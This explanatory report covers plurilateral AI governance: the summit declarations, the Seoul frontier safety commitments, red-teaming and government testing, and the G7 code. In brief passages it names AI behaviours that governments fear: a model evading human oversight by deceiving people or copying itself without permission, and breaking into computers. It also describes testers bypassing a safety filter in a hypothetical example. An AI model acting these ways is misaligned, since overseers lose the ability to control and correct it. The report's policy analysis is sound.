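# Plurilateral AI governance forums: how summits, government-company talks and red-teaming events set rules for frontier AI

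## What are plurilateral AI forums?

A plurilateral AI forum is a meeting or continuing process in which several governments that chose to take part try to agree on how companies should build, test and release the most capable AI systems. Most of these forums also include the companies. The best known is the series of summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This report also covers direct talks between a government and a group of companies, and events at which governments, companies and outside experts test AI models together. Almost everything that participants have agreed in these settings is voluntary.

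### Where the word comes from

"Plurilateral" is a term from trade law. Most World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements bind all 166 members, but under Article II of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a "plurilateral trade agreement" binds only the members that have accepted it and creates no obligations or rights for the others. *Plurilaterals*, an introductory guide by the WTO, lists four such agreements that survived from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, covering civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef.

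Plurilateral agreements are attractive because they can be reached faster. *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations*, an analysis by trade adviser Isaac Ouro-Nimini Hansen for Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, explains that the WTO's 166 members have different interests and find consensus increasingly hard to reach, while a smaller, self-selected group can start from what its members already want. The weakness is that countries whose participation is needed may stay out. Some major dairy exporters never signed the dairy agreement, so the signatories' attempt to cooperate on minimum prices failed, and they scrapped the agreement at the end of 1997.

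In the strict usage set out in *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, a bilateral agreement has two parties, a plurilateral one has more than two but fewer than all, and a multilateral one has every member. Diplomats also use "multilateral" loosely for any arrangement among many states, so "universal" is the safer word for a body open to all. AI diplomacy has adopted these trade terms. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments promised to support a research network spanning "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". But only the part of the meaning that concerns membership carried over, because AI summit declarations, unlike WTO plurilateral agreements, do not legally bind those who join them.

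A text can be plurilateral even if many countries endorse it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers of the New Delhi summit declaration. The declaration is still plurilateral because each government chose whether to endorse it, and roughly half the world's states did not. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an example of a universal text, the ethics recommendation that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. The UN has since added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) covers its first session, in Geneva.

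A forum is multi-stakeholder if companies, researchers or civil society groups take part alongside governments, whether or not it is plurilateral. Bletchley was both, whereas only governments are parties to the WTO's plurilateral agreements.

### Treaties, declarations and company pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law, whatever its title. A state that signs one usually still has to ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound by it. None of the summit declarations is a treaty, unlike the WTO's founding agreement.

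Those declarations are non-binding instruments, which state expectations without creating a legal duty. Lawyers often call them soft law. They can be approved much faster than a treaty, which commonly takes years to negotiate and ratify. On 5 February 2025, before that month's Paris summit, officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) under the heading "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). They asked each EU government for a yes or no by noon the next day.

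Companies cannot normally be parties to a treaty. At these forums they instead make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and no court enforces as such. The template is the set of promises that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 with the agreement of 16 companies. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promises cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count in late 2026.

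Each of the 16 developers committed to publish a policy, now called a frontier safety framework, that explains which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework must include risk thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop.

### Summits

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and other industry bodies, 46 universities and civil society groups, and seven international organisations. Not all of them took part in every session. The first day's discussions were broad, but on the second day the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten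 AI companies to discuss testing. China had agreed to the declaration the day before but is not listed among the participants in that session.

The host government largely sets the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a series that still runs on informal structures and "an ad hoc secretariat". Officials settle the declaration's wording before the leaders arrive. EU governments received a revised draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the final version. The draft had blanks for the endorsing countries, but otherwise the published declaration differs from it by little more than corrected spelling and grammar.

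Governments and companies have endorsed different documents at these summits. At Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed a declaration and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies made their own commitments, and more companies joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists additions up to February 2025. At New Delhi, the Indian government also announced a separate set of voluntary company commitments, Fortune (2026) reported.

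Countries can attend a summit without signing its statement. Participants from over 100 countries, including companies and researchers, attended the Paris summit, according to the copy of its statement released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that only 58 countries signed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

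A summit typically produces a declaration, some company pledges and perhaps a chair's summary. The host writes the summary on its own authority, so it can include ideas that not everyone accepted. Bletchley also had two lasting results, an international scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The institute was the first of several government bodies set up to test advanced AI models. Several of these, including the British and American ones, have since changed their names.

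The G7, a standing group of seven large advanced economies, produces similar texts without a special summit. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, G7 members released a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

### Direct talks between governments and companies

The second kind of venue is a much smaller meeting between senior officials of one government and company executives. The United States has used it most prominently. In July 2023, seven of the largest AI developers agreed to voluntary safeguards in talks with President Joe Biden's White House, including security testing and checks for bias and privacy risks, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. That September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened more companies, according to a White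 House fact sheet kept on Longterm Wiki.

The latest case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, named after the term that President Donald Trump wants federal agencies to use in place of "AI". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is a single page and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules.

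In government-company talks, one government and the companies agree on the text without other states. The result is a list of company promises, usually accompanied by a government fact sheet or a ceremony. With only one state involved, these talks are not strictly plurilateral. They belong with the summits because many of the same companies attend both and because summit participants also discuss the promises, as they did at Bletchley, where they considered the American voluntary measures alongside the EU's planned law and China's rules.

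### Shared testing and red-teaming events

At the third kind of venue, participants red-team an AI model instead of working on a text. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or check whether a model will break into a computer without permission. At a public red-teaming event, organisers set the tasks, developers provide access to their models, and outsiders with varied backgrounds attack them. In a government test, specialists from one or more safety institutes test the model, often behind closed doors. These tests are most useful before a model is released, and letting a government or outside tester examine a model at that stage is called pre-deployment access.

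The plan for government testing came out of the second-day session at Bletchley. Under *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued as chair, developers devise and run safety tests and fix the problems they find. Governments ensure that someone outside the company also evaluates models developed in their countries, before and after release. They plan to share the results with other countries where the model will be used, when they can do so safely. According to CSIS, seven leading developers based in France, Britain and the United States committed to pre-deployment testing at the new British institute.

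Testing events produce evidence, and participants normally have no declaration to sign. A developer agrees to take part, which gives the testers something to test, and the testers write up what they find. This evidence may be a list of weaknesses, a measurement of a dangerous capability, or a method that other testers can reuse.

### Why the companies are in the room

In these forums, governments invite AI companies to help set the rules the companies will follow, which governments do not ordinarily do, at least not so openly. They do it because they know less than the companies about the technology they want to govern. The Bletchley governments conceded that the capabilities behind the risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, private corporations develop most advanced systems, with too little transparency and information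 sharing.

Until a model is released, nobody outside the company that developed it can examine it without the company's help. The company also has the results of its internal tests, including the ones that went badly, and employs many of the people who know how to run such tests. Governments have tried to catch up in expertise by founding safety institutes, and the governments in the Bletchley testing session said they would explore skills exchanges and secondments.

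A legislature can order companies within its reach to disclose information, but a voluntary forum can only ask, and companies disclose with conditions. Under the Seoul commitments, companies explain publicly how they are keeping their promises, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company makes this judgment in the first instance. Companies may share more detailed information privately with "trusted actors", including their home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Nine of the 16 original signatories have their headquarters in the United States. A government with no frontier developer headquartered in its country is not the home government of any such company, so access to information is also unequal between states.

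The arrangement is awkward because the developers under scrutiny supply much of the evidence. Basu summed up the terms of the 2026 White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The main remedy is outside testing, which in a voluntary system also requires the developer's consent.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies agree voluntary safeguards with the White House | Carnegie Endowment |
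| September 2023 | The White House convenes further companies | Longterm Wiki |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 releases a code of conduct for AI developers | CSIS |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park: 28 countries and the EU agree a declaration | UK government |
| 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies back a plan for safety testing | UK government |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: leaders' declaration, ministers' statement and company commitments | Australian government |
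| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris: 58 countries sign a statement | Down To Earth |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund endorse a declaration | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Swissinfo |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Basu |

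The next summit, the fifth in the series, will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

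## What have governments agreed at the AI summits since Bletchley Park?

The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations rose from 28 in 2023 to 90 in 2026, while the promises in the declarations became weaker, as the verbs show. Governments that "resolve" or "plan" to do something state an intention that others can later check. Those that "recognise" a problem agree only that it exists, and those that "take note" of an initiative do not say whether they support it.

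### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU resolved to work together on AI risks through existing international bodies, to step up their cooperation on frontier AI and bring in more countries, to support a network of safety research, and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

The governments worried that someone might deliberately misuse a frontier model, or that developers might lose control of one whose behaviour did not match human intentions. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

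The governments were much vaguer about remedies. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", which meant that each country would write its own. The text is only a few pages long but uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Governments affirmed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They agreed to meet again in 2024 and set no other dates.

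This vagueness helps explain how China and the United States could endorse the same document. The signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China did not have to change its domestic rules or open Chinese companies to foreign testers. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed a more demanding proposal, that governments test models before release.

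### Seoul, May 2024

Six months after Bletchley, ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration. The UK government had listed the same ten countries for the testing session at Bletchley. The following day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but not this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

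The leaders mostly expressed support for work already under way, including a G7 code of conduct and the new AI safety institutes, which they wanted to link in an international network. The ministers went further and named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks, according to the text published by the Australian government. The first was giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and the second was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

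The ministers then made the most specific plan in any of the summit declarations, which was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also recognised that they had a role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks and in promoting outside evaluation of models developed in their countries.

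The Seoul texts had already lost some of Bletchley's emphasis. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in them, and the usual term is "severe". Safety had also become one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. But the ministers' statement was clearer than the Bletchley Declaration about what governments should work on next.

The Seoul texts contain no explanation for China's absence. The most likely reason it is missing from the leaders' declaration is the guest list, since the hosts had gathered the same group of American partners as on Bletchley's second day. The leaders also spoke of protecting "democratic values", a phrase missing from the Bletchley text. China's absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because a much broader group issued it and China had already accepted most of its content. References to human rights alone cannot have been the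 obstacle, since China had accepted them at Bletchley and, in Paris, signed a call for AI to be "human rights based".

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris and chaired it jointly with India. Much of the summit statement, in the English version released by the Prime Minister of Canada, describes things the participants had already done. They "have affirmed" six priorities, including wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Nine countries had launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

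Their clearest promise reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the UN. UN members had already outlined both in a 2024 agreement, the Global Digital Compact.

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement mentions neither thresholds nor frontier AI. Participants commended the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The only risks they said they would keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see.

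#### How many countries signed?

The figure of 58 countries is correct, but published totals vary. The think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave both 60 and 64.

The French presidency caused much of the confusion about the number of signatories. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered signatories. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and continues with organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. A count that stops at the Council of Europe gives 64. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), corrects these mistakes. It lists 60 signatories (58 countries,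 the EU and the African Union Commission), and the Canadian government's list is identical.

#### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. A spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, HCAMag reported. The prime minister's office told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

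The United States gave no immediate reason, so Vice President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to its thinking. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". The second remark is quoted in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI also cites a Times report that American officials had set conditions for the wording: no reference to existential risk, to AI's environmental impact or to the UN. If that is accurate, France met only the first condition, since the final statement refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment.

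Britain wanted the Paris statement to say more about governance and security, while the United States seems to have objected that there was already too much governance. A single redraft could not easily have satisfied both. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris, though their absence attracted far less attention.

### New Delhi, February 2026

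The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi declaration, which China, Russia and Iran also support. The summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India kept the declaration open to new signatories after the event. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92. Seven countries that signed in Paris are absent, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

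The declaration places almost no obligations on its supporters. They "take note" of six initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", supporters recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", along with a shared library of testing tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The closest they come to a general promise is in the last sentence, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

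The New Delhi declaration leaves out the Paris statement's references to the UN dialogue and scientific panel, human rights, and the earlier summits' safety work. It is close to what American officials reportedly wanted a year earlier, since it doesn't mention existential risk or the UN and discusses the environment mainly in terms of energy efficiency. This makes it easy to understand why the United States signed, though it doesn't prove that American officials shaped the text. Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement for saying too little about global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration says even less about governance and makes only general remarks about security.

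### How a summit text is made

The host circulates drafts of each declaration, "sherpas" (the personal representatives of presidents and prime ministers) do most of the bargaining, and each government then tells the host whether it will sign. There is no vote at the summit. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, so nobody is responsible for checking what happened to the last summit's plans. This is one reason the Seoul thresholds could disappear without anyone having to explain why.

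A government that dislikes a sentence in a summit declaration can ask the host to change it or decline to sign, but it cannot stop others from signing. The host has to choose between stronger wording and more signatures. France kept its references to the UN and the environment and lost the United States' signature. India produced a text that almost any government could accept, and almost every major AI power signed it.

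The Paris statement also shows how late the wording can change. During the preparations, France and India had set up a working group on AI governance, chaired by Singh and Verdier. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. It was meant to find points of consensus and map the areas in which AI needs governing.

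EU governments unanimously approved the summit statement on the evening of 6 February, after a deadline extension, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The text they received the next day, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still contained the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." This was the statement's only mention of seven months of work by 52 states and organisations. By 11 February, apparently within the last four days, it had been replaced by wording in which participants took note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums. The published documents do not show who asked for the change.

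### From safety to action to impact

The change of subject in the summits' names also shows in the vocabulary of the governments' official texts.

| Term | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "frontier" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "risk" | Yes | Yes | Once | No |
| "safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "human rights" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
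| "voluntary" | No | No | Once | Ten times |

Word counts are a crude measure, and some safety work continued outside the declarations. Paris had a "Trust in AI" track, which *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes as improving on what the first two summits had set up. The network of government testing institutes also held its second meeting there. But trust was only one of five themes, alongside the public interest, the future of work, innovation and global governance.

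The hosts had their own reasons for broadening the subject. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and CSIS reports that it announced commitments of more than €109 billion. In CSIS's view, inviting a wider range of participants helped France attract investment but made consensus much harder to reach. India organised its summit around seven themes, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and presented affordable access as the condition for every country to develop and use it. A government with no frontier developer may well find access to AI tools a more practical concern than the risk thresholds of companies based elsewhere.

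The declarations became weaker as the group grew, but the group's size may not be the cause. The most specific plan, on thresholds, came from the 28 participants in the Seoul ministers' session, not the 11 in the leaders' session. The host and the American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. Four summits are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

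The summits' most lasting product is a scientific assessment that Bengio's team began after Bletchley. The team published an interim version in time for Seoul, where the ministers resolved to support further reports and the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition followed in February 2026.

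The first report involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN, according to the British trade association techUK in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. Governments thus take part in the work, but their leaders don't have to negotiate the findings as they would a declaration. Ministers at Seoul described the interim version as independent.

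This probably explains why the report continued as the political language around it changed, even though neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it. A new host can choose a different theme without disrupting the experts' work. The drawback is that no government has to act on their findings. Officials can learn from the report which capabilities deserve attention, but turning such evidence into agreed thresholds, as the Seoul ministers had planned, still requires a political decision.

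### Geneva 2027 and the proposals for reform

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that, in 2028. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the declarations from Paris and New Delhi. Neither belonged to the smaller group that discussed testing at Bletchley and met again as leaders in Seoul. If past practice holds, the Swiss government, as host, will decide how much of the Geneva programme concerns frontier AI.

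A group led by Oxford researchers wants to reduce that dependence on the host. In a memo of January 2025, just before Paris, Velasco and colleagues argued that the series should keep its focus on the most capable AI systems because no other forum was dedicated to them. They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks:

- Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their expertise and whether they have legal authority over leading developers. The companies themselves could attend as observers.
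- Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with a wider set of countries and an agenda set by the host.

Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1. Its members would also choose hosts two years ahead, through a mix of bidding and regional rotation, and agree a multi-year agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a troika. A small permanent team would preserve records and experience between summits, and officials would hold technical meetings during the year to follow up earlier commitments.

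The memo's case is strongest on follow-up, because a body that kept records and met between summits would have had to report on the Seoul thresholds, even if only to admit that governments had dropped them. Some of its other proposals are weaker. Under its plan, hosts would still have final authority over what their summits produce, so a host with little interest in safety could let the subject lapse again. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a regular place in Track 1, although the memo says that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

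In July 2026, after two summits had moved in the opposite direction, Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. They acknowledged that Paris and New Delhi had increased international engagement, but argued that this growth should not detract from sustained work on frontier AI. The series has already partly met one of their earlier aims, since governments now know who will host the summits through 2028.

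The first argument against narrowing the series is that some countries would lose their place in negotiations on risk. The 2025 memo suggests 15 countries and the EU for Track 1, none of them African or Latin American. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, would move to a track that discusses opportunities, even though a dangerous model could harm their people too. The memo acknowledges the danger of seeming exclusive and calls for more attention to the Global South, but its proposed membership leaves the problem largely unsolved.

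The Paris summit's breadth also had benefits. *The AI Action Summit*, by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, describes a wider programme with a week of events involving thousands of people and hundreds of organisations, preceded by regular consultations and open calls for ideas. The events brought in people and subjects that a meeting confined to frontier AI would probably have left out, though they did not strengthen the governments' statement.

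A smaller group might not agree on more, either. Track 1 would include both the United States and China, which the small sessions at Bletchley and Seoul did not. That is one of its attractions, but it would also make the hardest disagreement, the one between those two countries, central to every negotiation. Velasco and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that sustained political will matters more than any particular design, and that rigid rules could drive participants away.

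The 2025 proposal would allow only Track 1 countries to host summits, and its suggested list of those countries omits Switzerland, the host of the Geneva summit. Yet the same memo recommends neutral venues to keep the major AI powers involved. A small permanent staff and technical meetings between summits would avoid this problem, because governments could set them up without first deciding which countries belong in Track 1.

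## What did AI developers promise at the AI summits and through the G7?

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set their own risk thresholds. The commitments are the most precise promises developers have made at any of the summits. Ministers announced a plan for common thresholds the next day, but none resulted. Seven developers had already published safety policies at Britain's request before the Bletchley summit. Some developers have since reported on how they follow a G7 code of conduct or made further promises in New Delhi in 2026.

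### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Some companies already had similar practices when Britain and South Korea secured the commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, an OpenAI executive compared the commitments to the Preparedness Framework OpenAI had adopted in 2023. The text in AGORA has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk (I to V), accountability inside the company (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

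Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. This qualification matters because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before release. Companies should also consider test results from independent evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.

The central promise, in paragraph II, is that each company will set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. The company will check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close the model is to doing so. It will also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted actors, including the company's home government where appropriate, should help define the thresholds.

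A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, or by estimated risk, such as the yearly chance of an attack that kills a given number of people. Risk is closer to what the public cares about, but it is much harder to estimate reliably. Outsiders can hold a company to either kind of threshold only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and the signatories accepted that this should be possible.

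Under paragraphs III and IV, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may then continue only if they judge that the risk left after safeguards will stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise in the British press release, but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

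In the next two paragraphs, companies commit to keep improving their methods of assessing and reducing risk, and to assign staff and sufficient resources to the work. Under paragraph VII they commit to report publicly on all of this, subject to the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. Under paragraph VIII they only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks, their frameworks and whether they follow them, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

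The only deadline is in the preamble, where companies promise to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. The preamble also lists good practices, which the companies affirmed without dates or measures. These include internal and external red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

Companies may also change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons. For example, METR's *Published company policies*, a collection kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026.

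### Who signed

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

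MLex (2025) reported that the British government added the four later names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Any of the four without a framework therefore had almost no time to write one by the original deadline.

Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of other Chinese firms a substantial limitation. Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest developers, still have not signed. Both companies, along with 01.AI and Zhipu, signed a separate Chinese pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. Its signatories promise, among other things, to research the risks of AI agents and robots and to share their findings publicly.

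### A worked example: a model nears a threshold

Under the Seoul commitments, each developer chooses its own tests and risk thresholds, and largely whom to consult. For example, a developer's framework might name one intolerable risk, a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer might measure this with 100 laboratory problems and set the threshold at 60 correct answers. It would have to explain why it chose 60 and describe the kind of harm it has in mind, but a competitor could use the same test and choose 80. When the companies signed, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, argued that thresholds need to be "interoperable", but the signatories did not promise this.

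Before release, the model solves 57 problems. The developer has promised to monitor how close its models come to the threshold, so it can't treat this result as an ordinary pass. But the commitments contain no safety margin that would trigger action at 57, and no firm duty to tell a government. The developer also decides how thoroughly to test. A model often performs better with more time, better instructions or access to software tools, so a score of 57 may partly reflect a weak test. The developer can run a more thorough test, invite an outside evaluator, or do neither and release the model.

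Suppose the developer does run a harder test, and the model solves 64 problems. The developer now has to follow the procedure in its own framework. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that blocks harmful answers, and tightens the security around the weights. The model still has the underlying ability, but the developer may release it without any outsider's agreement if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

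Then testers find a way around the filter, and the developer can't fix it. This could be the extreme case in paragraph IV, in which the company must stop. The paragraph has no exception for lost revenue or for a competitor that is about to release a similar model. The developer still decides whether the extreme case has arisen. It might conclude that releasing the model only to vetted laboratories keeps the risk low enough. It might also raise the threshold to 70, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons, which critics could then examine.

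Real frameworks can be less exact than this invented one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a developer has even more room to decide that 57 or 64 is acceptable.

### The safety policies published before Bletchley

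Britain's preparations for the first summit already included the idea of stopping at a threshold. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, released on 27 October, five days before the summit, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as having replied. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also lists Inflection. All seven later signed the Seoul commitments, Google DeepMind through its parent company.

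The government chose nine topics, including testing, the security of model weights and controls on training data, and each company wrote its own answers. The first topic was "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer would state in advance which risks it monitors, whom it notifies, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. This resembled the later Seoul promise, but in 2023 it was only a suggestion. The government published its own list of possible practices on the same day and stressed that companies did not have to adopt them.

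A company could therefore answer the request by describing what it was already doing. For example, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), which follows the nine topics, reports that the company had added people to its red team. Such answers let the public compare companies, but each company could still choose how much to promise.

### The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 governments wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* under Japan's presidency in 2023, and their leaders welcomed it in a joint statement. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The G7 offered it as "voluntary guidance" to follow while governments worked on more detailed rules. Unlike at Seoul, no fixed group of companies signed it at a ceremony. Any company, university or public body that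 develops such systems may endorse it.

The Hiroshima code covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments. Organisations should test models for weapons-related and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. They should also protect personal data and intellectual property, help users identify AI-generated content, and direct their work towards problems such as climate change and health. The code also prohibits, in general terms, systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it has no thresholds and no procedure for deciding which risks are substantial. In the worked example, a developer following only this code would have to test the model and reduce the risks it found, but would not have to name any score in advance.

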